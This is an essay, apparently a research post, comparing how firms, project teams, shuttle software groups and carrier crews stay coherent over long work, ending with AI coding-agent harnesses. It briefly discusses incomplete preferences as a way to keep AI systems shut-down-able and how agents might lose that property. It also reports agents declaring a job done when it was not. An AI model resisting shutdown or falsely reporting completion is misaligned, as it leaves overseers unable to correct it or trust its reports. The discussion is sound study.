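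Competition had not forced the mills to improve either. A well-run firm could have expanded and taken its rivals' customers, but owners would not trust outsiders with important decisions, partly because Indian courts were unlikely to recover anything a manager stole. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supervise it. A firm's total employment had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had, but only 0.22 with the quality of its management. The best-managed firm had just one production plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to help him run more. A 50 percent tariff on imported fabric also kept out Chinese rivals.

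Katja Grace counted competition among the pressures toward coherence, but these mills show that it can be weak, at least where something prevents better firms from growing. An AI company could copy a better agent without needing more family members to manage the copies, so the mills give little guidance on how fast competition would work among AI agents. Even among the mills, the improved practices led firms to open more plants within three years, according to the 2013 article by Bloom and colleagues.

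### Which practices lasted

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. A daily meeting may continue from habit for a while, but someone has to call it, read the figures and insist on repairs. When the manager who did this leaves, the next one may see the meeting only as a chore. Like the stored information that Gács studied, the mills' routines seem to have needed active maintenance. It is less clear why half of the practices survived. They may have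 become habits that needed little attention, or managers who stayed may have defended them.

During the trial, owners handed over more decisions to plant managers as the records improved, although the consultants had given no advice about delegation. Bloom and colleagues estimate that where practices improved by a typical amount, the owner went from visiting daily to visiting three times a week. The plant manager might also start to hire weavers and award small bonuses. Owners felt able to delegate largely because daily figures on stock and output made it harder for a manager to steal unnoticed.

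A mill could thus run better with its owner present less often, which supports the view that structure can replace much supervision. But the owner could stay away because he could see from the figures when he needed to come back. Ryan Greenblatt's comparison with a manager and a myopic employee fits these mills well, since records and meetings allowed one manager to direct more employees. The trial compared different practices, but every owner had a stake in the profits, so it didn't show how a mill would run under an owner indifferent to profit. Some routines lapsed when directors were short of time, which suggests that such a mill would have lost more of them.

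## Firms whose departments want different things

In the Indian mills, one family controlled spending and hiring, so the owner could settle arguments between managers himself. In many larger firms, sales, engineering and finance have separate targets, and each has some power to block the others. Such a firm may have no consistent ranking of its options even if every employee has one.

### Voting in a circle

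Suppose a pump maker has to choose one plan for next year. It can launch a new model (A), redesign its main pump (B) or shorten its catalogue (C). Sales wants something new to show customers. Engineering wants to fix the main pump and dreads supporting another model. Finance wants to cut costs, and thinks a new model would at least bring in money sooner than a redesign.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
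|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | A | B | C |
| Engineering | B | C | A |
| Finance | C | A | B |

A firm's departments can each rank plans A, B and C consistently while their majority votes form a cycle. If sales and finance prefer A to B, sales and engineering prefer B to C, and engineering and finance prefer C to A, then every plan loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

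A firm that let a majority change the plan at any meeting could lose money this way. If it starts with A, one majority will move it to C, another to B, and a third back to A. If each change wastes $50,000 of preparation, and each majority thinks the change is worth that much, the firm ends up with its original plan and $150,000 less. The office worker who kept changing rooms fell into the same money pump, but in the firm no individual has circular preferences.

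Circles need not be common. Three departments can rank three plans in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a circle, so departments with random rankings would vote in a circle about 6 percent of the time. Some kinds of disagreement never produce one. For example, if the departments disagree only about how much to spend, and each likes a plan less the further it is from the amount it favours, one plan will always beat or tie with each of the others.

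Ordinary rules, such as a budget limit, can stop a circle when one arises. Suppose the new model would cost $4 million, the redesign $8 million and the shorter catalogue $1 million. A budget of $5 million rules out the redesign, and the shorter catalogue then beats the new model. The departments still disagree, though, and a budget of $9 million the following year would make the redesign affordable and bring the circle back.

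The firm could also hold two votes and treat the result as final. If it votes on A against B, and then on the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If it starts with B against C and brings in A last, A wins. As long as departments vote for the plan they prefer, the last plan to enter wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome. But a department may anticipate this and vote for a plan it likes less. In the first order, if sales votes for A over B, it ends up with C, its least favourite plan. If it votes for B instead, B wins that vote and then beats C.

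If each department can instead veto changes, the firm keeps whichever plan it has, because any change would make at least one department worse off. Two otherwise identical firms will therefore keep different plans if one starts with A and the other with B.

A two-year project can continue under any of these rules if nobody reopens the decision, but none of the rules gives the departments a common ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few mild conditions can turn every set of consistent individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, unless one member's preferences always prevail. The mill owners came close to having that power. Vetoes also let a single department keep a plan going after it has stopped making sense.

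### Goals that take turns

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who bargain over what it will do. They rejected the usual economic picture of a firm as a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. Members secure one another's cooperation with money and promises about policy, such as a guaranteed research budget. The bargaining produces separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The firm may never decide how much profit it would give up for another percentage point of market share.

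Cyert and March thought that firms only partly resolve the conflicts between these targets. Each department works on its own part of the problem. The targets are levels the coalition will accept, not maximums, so a firm can often meet several at once. When it can't, it deals with them in turn, starting with whichever it is failing to meet.

Suppose the pump maker wants to deliver at least 95 percent of orders on time and to hold no more than 65 days' worth of stock. In March it holds 60 days' worth but delivers only 90 percent of orders on time. After customers complain, it raises its stock to 70 days, and on-time deliveries rise to 96 percent. In June the finance department notices that stock is over the limit, so the firm cuts it back to 60 days, and on-time deliveries fall to 90 percent again. No single ranking of the two situations fits both decisions. Yet the firm stays close to both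 targets without having to decide which matters more.

Firms also build up what Cyert and March called slack, such as more staff or higher pay than they need. In good years this lets every department get most of what it wants, and in bad years the firm can cut the slack before the departments have to fight.

Their theory rests on case studies and computer models of a few firms, so it shows how a firm can operate without a common ranking, but not how many firms do, or how well. An earlier study by Cyert, Herbert Simon and Donald Trow offers similar evidence. Egidi recounts in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1994) that an observer followed the decisions of one firm's executives for several months. The executives spent some of their effort choosing among options and some searching for the knowledge they needed to choose. Egidi adds that when people understand a problem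 this poorly, their preferences have large gaps and their decisions are inconsistent over time.

Pursuing goals one at a time suits a firm's routine work, such as selling pumps every week. It is riskier for a two-year redesign, which may lose its engineers whenever the firm is falling short of another target. To protect the redesign, the firm can set aside money that other departments can't spend, or appoint a project leader who keeps drawing attention back to it.

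### Routines in a card game

Much of a firm's work follows routines without coming up for a decision. Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organizations learn by turning the lessons of their history into routines that guide behavior. Routines can also limit conflict between departments. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared them to a truce, because departments that want to change a settled way of working may have to reopen old arguments.

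In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game to study how routines form. The game uses the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on a board, two face up and two face down. One of the face-up places is the target, and a hand ends when the red two is there.

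The players take turns either swapping the card they hold for one on the board or passing. One player may swap with the target only if the new card there has the same colour, and the other only if it has the same number. They can't talk or see each other's cards, and every move reduces the pair's pay.

Suppose the target holds the black four. The number player can replace it with the red four, and the colour player can then replace that with the red two. Or the colour player can replace the black four with the black two, and the number player can then replace that with the red two. Either way, each player has to find one card and rely on the partner to find the other.

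With practice, pairs became faster and more reliable, and they increasingly repeated the same sequences of moves. Egidi and Narduzzo's *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* reports that the median pair in this experiment used one particular sequence in more than a quarter of its hands. Pairs that used it more often tended to need more moves overall. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores part of the routine in procedural memory, which holds skills that people perform fairly automatically and find hard to describe.

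Egidi repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and found that players learned a few simple rules, such as picking up a useful card when it was face up, rather than the whole solution. Each pair's routine emerged from the two players' rules together.

Egidi and Narduzzo then tested whether pairs keep using a routine after it stops suiting the hands they are dealt. They split about 60 pairs into two groups and gave each pair 15 training hands. One group's hands were easier to solve by the first method, and the other group's by the second. Both groups then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands. On these hands, 27 of the pairs used the method they had trained on about nine times out of ten, even when the other would have been shorter. In Egidi's earlier experiment, which had no such training, most pairs used both methods.

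Sticking to one method hurt these pairs surprisingly little. They averaged about 6 moves a hand, while the 11 pairs that switched between methods in a coordinated way averaged 6.2. When a pair uses both methods, a player who picks up a card can't be sure that the partner understands why, and misunderstandings waste the moves that a better method would have saved. A routine that fits badly may therefore still take fewer moves than working out a new one with a partner.

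Some groups are better than others at revising a routine. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks had 168 people play an extended version of the game and told them, without warning, to switch roles. The experimenters had tried to make some groups better able to change their routines, and those groups used resources more efficiently, improved their coordination over time and chose more suitable sequences of moves. They also acted more deliberately, which suggests that adapting a routine takes some of the thought that the routine normally saves.

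The card players resemble employees with local competence, but unlike quarrelling departments, they shared a goal. The experimenters paid each pair jointly, and both players wanted to finish in as few moves as possible. The game is good evidence that a team with a shared goal can manage without a shared plan, but it doesn't test teams whose members have different goals.

### Why a group's judgments have to fit together

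In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can act effectively over time, and keep its commitments to others, only if its judgments are consistent with one another. Majority voting doesn't guarantee consistent judgments.

Suppose the pump maker's three directors agree that they should launch the new model if there is enough demand and the factory can make it, and not otherwise.

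| | Enough demand? | Can the factory make it? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole agrees that both conditions for a launch are met and still rejects the launch. If it voted on the three questions months apart, it might sign distribution contracts after the first vote, buy machines after the second, and cancel the launch after the third.

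List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent judgments if it treats all members equally, handles every question in the same way, and works for any consistent views the members hold. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to relax one of these requirements. For example, the board could vote only on the two launch conditions and let the answers decide the launch. The board would then favor launching the model even though two of its three directors oppose it.

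This argument is strongest within a single project, where later steps build on earlier decisions. New machines, for example, are of little use if the firm cancels the launch. But List and Pettit's argument concerns the group's judgments about connected questions and doesn't require one ranking of everything the firm might do. The pump maker can keep its decisions about the new model consistent even while its departments disagree about whether a new model was the best plan.

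The person who keeps those decisions consistent doesn't have to want the new model either. A board secretary with no interest in pumps could read the minutes of earlier votes and point out the contradiction, though the directors would still have to care enough to resolve it.

### Whether a committee gains by becoming a single agent

In the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that a committee whose members can each veto a change may be impossible to exploit even though no utility function describes its choices. The pump maker under the veto rule is an example. It never pays for a series of changes that leaves it back where it started, because somebody always objects to one of the steps.

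Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that this was not the full answer. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, argues that such a committee can do better by making its preferences complete. They wrote it partly because of Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that people could shut them down more easily. If agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard may not last.

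The essay's example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities for the toppings:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for the one they have, and either friend can refuse. Both would happily swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, these deadlocks are not indifference, so no utility function describes the pair's choices.

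John and David can gain by trading vetoes. If John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, they may end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni. Whether both benefit depends on how often each swap is offered. Suppose they expect to be offered anchovy in place of mushroom on 20 evenings, and pepperoni in place of anchovy on 60. If they accept every time, they will eat 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 40 fewer anchovy and 60 more pepperoni. John gains 100 points of utility, but David loses 20, so he would refuse the deal.

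Wentworth and his co-author solve this with a lottery. John would give up his veto for certain, and David would give up his with a probability of one third. On average, they would then accept 20 of the 60 pepperoni offers, which would replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones and leave the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. Each friend could expect to gain 20 points. Wentworth and his co-author argue that a group of utility maximizers can turn itself into a single utility maximizer by repeating such deals.

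The argument shows that a gain is possible but not that groups will obtain it. Wentworth and his co-author acknowledge that bargaining may break down and that the argument assumes members agree about which offers are likely. Contracts also take time and money to write, and two people with private information may fail to make a deal that would benefit both. David has a one-in-three chance of losing the lottery and ending up worse off than before, so someone may have to hold him to the contract.

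The pump maker's three plans offer no gain of this kind, because no plan is better than another for all three departments. But departments face many decisions, and finance might accept the redesign this year in return for spending cuts next year. The promises about policy that Cyert and March described work much like these contracts. A firm that made every bargain that benefits all sides would come much closer to having complete preferences. Firms that still pursue their goals one at a time evidently leave many of these bargains unmade, perhaps because making them would cost more than they would gain. *Why Not Subagents?* raises the same puzzle about markets. Most economists deny that a market behaves like one agent, and if they are right, someone should be able to earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

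### Whether smarter organizations seem more coherent

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people he knew to judge how capable and how coherent organizations were. The organizations judged more capable tended to be judged less coherent, the opposite of what one might expect if coherence brings such gains. He proposes that as an entity becomes smarter, its behavior tends to become more inconsistent and self-defeating, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence.

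Sohl-Dickstein's 14 subjects all had or were working toward doctorates and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five subjects, including one who had helped make the lists, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein explained in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function would account for the entity's behavior, how closely that behavior matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. He did not tell the subjects his hypothesis.

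Within each category, including organizations, the subjects judged smarter entities to be less coherent, although organizations as a group did not fall on the same line as individual people. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that internal rules may let an organization direct many people toward a more coherent goal than they could pursue alone. He also warns against reading much into comparisons between categories, since at least one subject ranked every organization as smarter than every individual simply because organizations consist of people.

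The subjects largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks they may have understood the question differently, and he calls the survey a pilot with suggestive results. The pattern was large compared with the statistical error in the average rankings, but that doesn't show what the rankings measured.

Critics focused on Sohl-Dickstein's definition of coherence. One pointed out that a simple thermostat counts as highly coherent by this standard, although it responds to only one thing and would go on heating a room with the window open. A simple entity is easy to describe as pursuing one goal, but a capable organization does many things in many settings, and an outsider may mistake that variety for confusion. The definition also combined having complicated goals with undermining oneself, although an organization can have complicated goals without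 undermining itself.

The way the organizations were chosen may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose there are 100 institutions, 25 for each combination of smart or not and coherent or not, so that the two qualities are unrelated. If the 25 that are neither smart nor coherent never become well known, a list of famous institutions will contain 50 smart ones, half of them coherent, and 25 others, all of them coherent. The smart ones will look less coherent than the others only because the list leaves out the institutions that are neither. This objection is weaker for the animals and plants, which can be well known without being smart or coherent.

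Other critics accepted the pattern but denied that it was reassuring. Humans may be incoherent, they argued, but they still build roads and helicopters, and risk depends on how much an entity can change the world. Sohl-Dickstein himself notes that an entity's effectiveness depends roughly on its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agency whose 10 employees spend 90 percent of their time on its mission has the equivalent of 9 people working on it, while a much less coherent agency whose 1,000 employees spend 40 percent of their time on the mission has the equivalent of 400.

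Experiments on AI models followed in 2026. For organizations, Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring the share of money, staff or time that goes to activities with no direct link to the mission. Researchers would have to decide awkward cases, such as whether to count fundraising. But the measure would distinguish a pump maker that spends $150,000 changing plans and ends up back at its original one from a pump maker whose departments disagree just as much but keep their current plan because of a veto.

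## Large projects and the space shuttle's software: how reliable long human work is

The argument from employees and firms assumes that people complete long projects reliably. Reliability here means the share of projects of a given kind and length that reach their goal within stated limits of time, cost and quality. Large projects have a poor record by that standard, although the people who set the limits are partly to blame.

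### How often large projects meet their targets

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford, compares what sponsors promise with what they deliver. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he described an "iron law" of the biggest projects: they run over budget and over time, over and over again. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives figures for more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. About 48 percent kept to their budgets, 8.5 percent kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

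In these figures, a railway that opens a month late counts as a miss, just like one that runs out of money halfway. The projects are also not a random sample, because researchers can use only those for which they can find both the original forecast and the outcome. Such projects may be better managed than average, because somebody kept records, or worse managed, because auditors investigate scandals.

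Critics also dispute where to start measuring. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) lists Peter Love, a construction researcher, alongside Flyvbjerg as a major contributor to this research. Love objects to comparing the final cost with the early estimate used to approve a project, since the design usually changes afterwards. If a government approves a road at $100 million, adds two junctions, signs a contract for $130 million and pays $140 million, the overrun is 40 percent from the decision but only 8 percent from the contract. Taxpayers can use the first figure to see how far the cost exceeded what they were promised, but the second is a better guide to how well the builders worked.

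Most IT projects go tolerably well, but a few go disastrously. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) analysed 1,471 IT projects, mostly at American public agencies, and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. One project in six overran its budget by 200 percent on average and its schedule by almost 70 percent. Those projects add about 33 points to the average cost overrun (200 ÷ 6), so the rest must have averaged about 8 percent under budget.

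Finishing under budget isn't always a success. *Double Whammy* (2013), from the same research programme, reports that most projects that finished far under budget had lost part of their funding. In the public-sector sample of *Overspend?* (2013), the typical project kept to its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. However, 18 percent of projects went out of control, and these typically cost 130 percent more than planned.

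Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that these overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. Under one power law, for example, each doubling of the overrun halves the number of projects that exceed it. If 16 projects in 100 overran by more than 50 percent, 8 would overrun by more than 100 percent, 4 by more than 200 percent and 2 by more than 400 percent.

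A good record is therefore weaker evidence of a manager's skill than it seems. If one project in six goes badly wrong whoever runs it, a manager has a 16 percent chance of completing ten in a row without a disaster. *Double Whammy* makes this point well, but its rule for predicting disasters is faulty because the forecast depends on the choice of units. For a project that is 20 percent over budget halfway through, the rule predicts a final overrun of 20^2.1, or about 540, percent. If we write the same overrun as 0.2, the rule gives 0.2^2.1, or about 3 percent.

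### Optimistic forecasts

A project can miss its targets because the targets were impossible to meet. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Four still hadn't handed it in two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

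In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary assignments. On average, the 62 who had an outside deadline expected to need 5.9 days and took 11.0, but the work was due in 12.9. They were more reliable at meeting the deadline, which 81 percent did, than at finishing when they had predicted, which 39 percent did. Their completion times closely followed the deadlines, with a correlation of 0.82. This doesn't show that having a deadline caused them to finish, because teachers probably allow more time for longer assignments.

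Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while they made a prediction. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were plans for the task, 7 percent concerned past experience, and 3 percent concerned what might go wrong this time. In another study, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. This is good evidence that people forecast badly because they ignore their own record. It is weaker evidence of why the work takes so long, because a student who remembers that she always puts her work off can correct her forecast and still put the work off.

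*Backward planning* reviews research that found the same optimism in tasks at work. For large projects, though, Flyvbjerg thinks psychology is only part of the explanation. Sponsors compete for money, and those who deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits are more likely to get it. He calls the result "survival of the unfittest".

Choosing among projects can produce overruns even if every sponsor is honest. For example, three bridges might each cost $100 million to build, while careful engineers estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. A government that picks the bridge with the lowest estimate will overrun by 25 percent, even though nobody had inconsistent preferences and the builders did nothing wrong.

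A project can also miss its forecast without missing its goal. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973, cost $102 million, and became one of the most famous buildings in the world.

### The shuttle's flight software

The programmers who wrote the flight software for NASA's space shuttle had a much better record, at least on quality. Their program controlled the shuttle, including its engines, from launch to landing. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), it had about 420,000 lines of code, and the group maintained another 1.4 million lines for building and testing it. About 275 people worked on it at a division of IBM that later became part of Loral.

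Before anyone wrote code, NASA and its contractors agreed in great detail on what the code had to do. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson recounts in a column for Communications of the ACM that they still changed the requirements more than 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight in 1981. A NASA board ranked the proposed changes, analysts worked out what each would affect, and no programmer could change the code without changing the specification to match. The shuttle's engineers controlled who could revise the plan and made sure everyone worked from the revised version, rather than trying to plan for every surprise.

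A separate group then tested the finished program as a customer would. The physicist Richard Feynman examined the arrangement while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that these testers took an "adversary attitude" toward the developers. Everyone treated an error at this stage as very serious, and the testers had found only about six in the whole history of the program.

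The group also kept a record of every fault, including how long it had existed and why nobody had caught it sooner. According to the National Research Council, when engineers found a fault, they removed it, identified its root cause, fixed the weakness in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. The managers at the Indian mills similarly traced defects to particular looms, but the shuttle group also asked why its own inspections had failed.

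### Errors that flew

The shuttle's software had defects, though admirers often say it had none. Leveson calls their claim a myth, and the most detailed figures support her. They come from *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), which draws on Orr's own years of checking the program. Engineers logged 2,764 errors before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 of them could have killed the crew. Over the 25 years after *Challenger* was lost, people found more than 300 errors that had been in the program at the time.

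The crew of the second flight encountered one serious fault in September 1981 while practising an emergency landing in Spain. All four main computers froze at once. A routine had restarted before finishing its first run, and the program had jumped to an unrelated piece of code. The four computers checked one another several hundred times a second, but they ran identical programs and so failed together, much like the copies in von Neumann's example that all have the same wrong wiring. A separately written backup program took over after ten seconds. The fault had been on board during the first flight, but it would have occurred only if three engines had failed, the last two within about a second of each other.

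Another error was found hours before a launch in August 1984. A hardware test showed that a delay between two commands could interfere with releasing the boosters, and Orr puts the chance of that delay at one in six. NASA postponed the launch for two days while engineers fixed the program. A third error flew on 24 missions before anyone noticed it. Only a rare sequence of engine failures would have triggered it, but it could then have left the shuttle unable to steer, and the backup would not have helped.

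United Space Alliance (2001), which later maintained the software, claimed that nobody had ever discovered a critical error in flight. This is consistent with Orr's account, but it makes the record sound better than it was, because people found critical errors on the ground, some of them after the software had flown. Even so, NASA's risk analysts estimated the chance of a fatal software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the programme, compared with 1 in 12 and 1 in 90 for losing the shuttle from any cause.

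Several of the dangerous faults were in emergency procedures that crews rarely used. Leveson notes that outside reviewers had found that inspections paid too little attention to abnormal conditions. So the process was weakest in situations that people had not thought through, as we would expect from Soares's argument. Astronauts or ground controllers could usually step in when the software malfunctioned in orbit.

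This quality took a lot of time and labour. NASA spent six to nine months testing each version after delivery. Before the first flight, test computers were so scarce that Orr got three hours on one each weekend, so an 18-hour test took him six or seven weeks. Feynman reported that some managers wanted to cut back the elaborate testing to save money, and he urged NASA to resist.

The process also depended on the people who ran it. Many programmers stayed for decades, and some were friends and neighbours of astronauts. Leveson reports that engineers usually traced errors in the flight software to lapses in the process or to periods of low morale. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, acknowledged problems with morale and staff turnover, especially from 1993 to 1998, when aerospace companies were merging. We therefore can't tell from the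 shuttle group how well its procedures would have worked with indifferent staff.

### Who held the goal

NASA signed a separate contract for the software instead of leaving it to the company that built the shuttle, so the programmers answered directly to NASA's managers. Before every flight, the software group's senior technical manager went to Florida and signed a certificate that the software would not endanger the shuttle. The duty belonged to his position, so if he couldn't go, a formal line of succession determined who would sign.

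A few people also had to understand how the whole program fitted together. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a good system needs "conceptual integrity". Its parts should follow a single set of design ideas, which must come from one person or very few people who agree. He preferred to leave out good features that didn't fit the rest.

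Part of his case is that having one designer per team reduces the communication a project needs. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, and any pair may have to settle how their work fits together. If the same people work in 20 teams with one designer each, only 190 pairs of designers have to agree.

*Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) describes the shuttle's software as an example of Brooks's approach. A few people designed the architecture and the connections between its parts, and managers made sure that programmers implemented only those ideas. One NASA engineer, John Garman, wrote the top-level description of the system. Two colleagues wrote the detailed requirements for guidance and for managing the shuttle's other systems.

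Brooks argued from experience and didn't compare similar projects with and without a chief designer. If he is right, designing a complicated system takes somebody who understands the whole, as well as people who are good at their own parts. That person needs a coherent design but doesn't need unified preferences.

Flyvbjerg also writes that megaprojects often have managers who lack deep experience in the field and who keep changing during the project. This doesn't establish that the changes cause the failures, since sponsors also replace managers in response to a project that is already failing.

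### Aircraft carriers with changing crews

The US Navy's aircraft carriers are among the most dangerous workplaces in the world, yet they have few accidents despite constant changes of crew. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed flight operations aboard two carriers under four different captains. Almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months, and half of the officers changed every year. Nobody on board knew every task that safe flying required, and nobody had written down the whole process.

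Carrier crews retained their knowledge partly because chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spent long careers moving between similar ships. Many officers had also served on other carriers, and almost everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another. The Navy could not safely cut the time this took. When it shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

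Authority on an aircraft carrier shifted with the task. The ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt work if he saw danger, and superiors would not punish him for being wrong. Officers planned the next day's flights by bargaining. Each resisted demands that might endanger his own unit while pressing other units for as much support as he could get, and they seldom needed a superior to break a deadlock. Their bargaining resembled that in Cyert and March's firm, but the officers had a stronger reason to cooperate, because each benefited when the whole ship did well.

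Crews also checked one another continuously. The cables that stop a landing aircraft run to four engines, which sailors must set for the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people might listen to the settings over the radio, ready to react to anything unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times, requiring about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues used experienced sailors' recollections to estimate that the Navy as a whole made about one serious uncorrected error per million settings.

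The three researchers wrote for a naval journal, thanked the Navy as their host, and did not compare these ships with a carrier that performed badly. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that such studies covered only parts of larger organizations, and those parts may not have been typical of the whole. *Enterprise* itself ran aground on a rock off San Diego in this period. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the number of naval aircraft destroyed fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, but the Navy also adopted angled decks and better landing systems over those years, so its organization can't explain the whole decline.

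Carriers seem to contradict Brooks, since no small group designed the way they work. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and can correct its methods by trial and error, whereas the shuttle's designers had to make thousands of new parts fit together before the first flight. Carriers are therefore good evidence that an organization can pursue a goal for decades while its members come and go, but little evidence that bargaining between units can produce a complicated new design.

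Routines can also outlive their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain, until a First World War veteran recognized that the soldier was holding horses that were no longer there. On the carriers, young officers brought new ideas and old chiefs defended tradition, so people regularly had to justify what they did.

### Forecasts, preferences, structure and owners

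We can't tell from overruns alone whether people forecast badly or worked badly. A project that takes 50 weeks is 43 percent late if its sponsor promised 35. If the sponsor had looked up similar projects and promised 50, the same work would have been on time. The thesis students' results are convincing evidence that poor forecasting explains some of the overrun, and competition for funding adds to it on large projects.

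The evidence for conflicting preferences is weaker. Researchers who collect figures on overruns don't measure what anyone wants. A sponsor who hides the true cost from a government has interests that conflict with the government's, but each may have coherent preferences. Present bias may have delayed some of the theses, though Buehler and colleagues did not test for it.

The effects of structure and ownership are hard to separate, because whoever owns a project usually builds its structure. The shuttle programme allows a rough comparison, since NASA was responsible for both the software and the rockets. Feynman judged the software checking to be of the highest quality, but he thought people working on the boosters and main engines had gradually fooled themselves into accepting lower standards. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers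 put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. It badly wanted every flight to succeed, but that was evidently not enough to keep standards high throughout the programme. The software group had independent testers whose job was to find faults, which may explain much of the difference, although software is also easier to test repeatedly than a rocket engine.

The shuttle's software and the carriers are both examples of long, difficult work that succeeded with people steering it. Changes to the shuttle's requirements went to a board whose members knew what the software was for, and carrier crews learned what the ship had to do from the people they replaced. But the steering passed between people and committees, and no single person had to keep it up from beginning to end.

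## AI agents given written plans, tests and reviewers

Engineers who build AI agents can delete an agent's task list or its reviewer and run the same model again, or keep the harness and put a better model in it. Researchers can't similarly remove a surgeon's concern for her patients to see what a checklist achieves without it. In 2025 and 2026, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described experiments like these on software projects that took agents from a few hours to several weeks. They were reporting on their own products, often from a single run of each arrangement, so their accounts are better evidence of how long projects go wrong than of how often they succeed.

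### Passing work from one session to the next

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A large program doesn't fit, so an agent builds it over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the others. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes using a simple harness that repeatedly restarted Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website. In some sessions the agent tried to build the whole site at once and filled its context window halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. In some later sessions it saw how much already worked and declared the job done.

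Anthropic's engineers added structure to prevent both failures:

1. The first session turns the request into a list of features that a user could check, and marks them all as failing. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features. This session also writes a script that sets up the program and starts a progress file.
2. Each later session begins by reading the progress file and the record of earlier changes to the code.
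3. It builds one feature, tests it and marks whether it passes.
4. Before it ends, it updates the progress file and leaves the code tidy enough for another session to start on something new.

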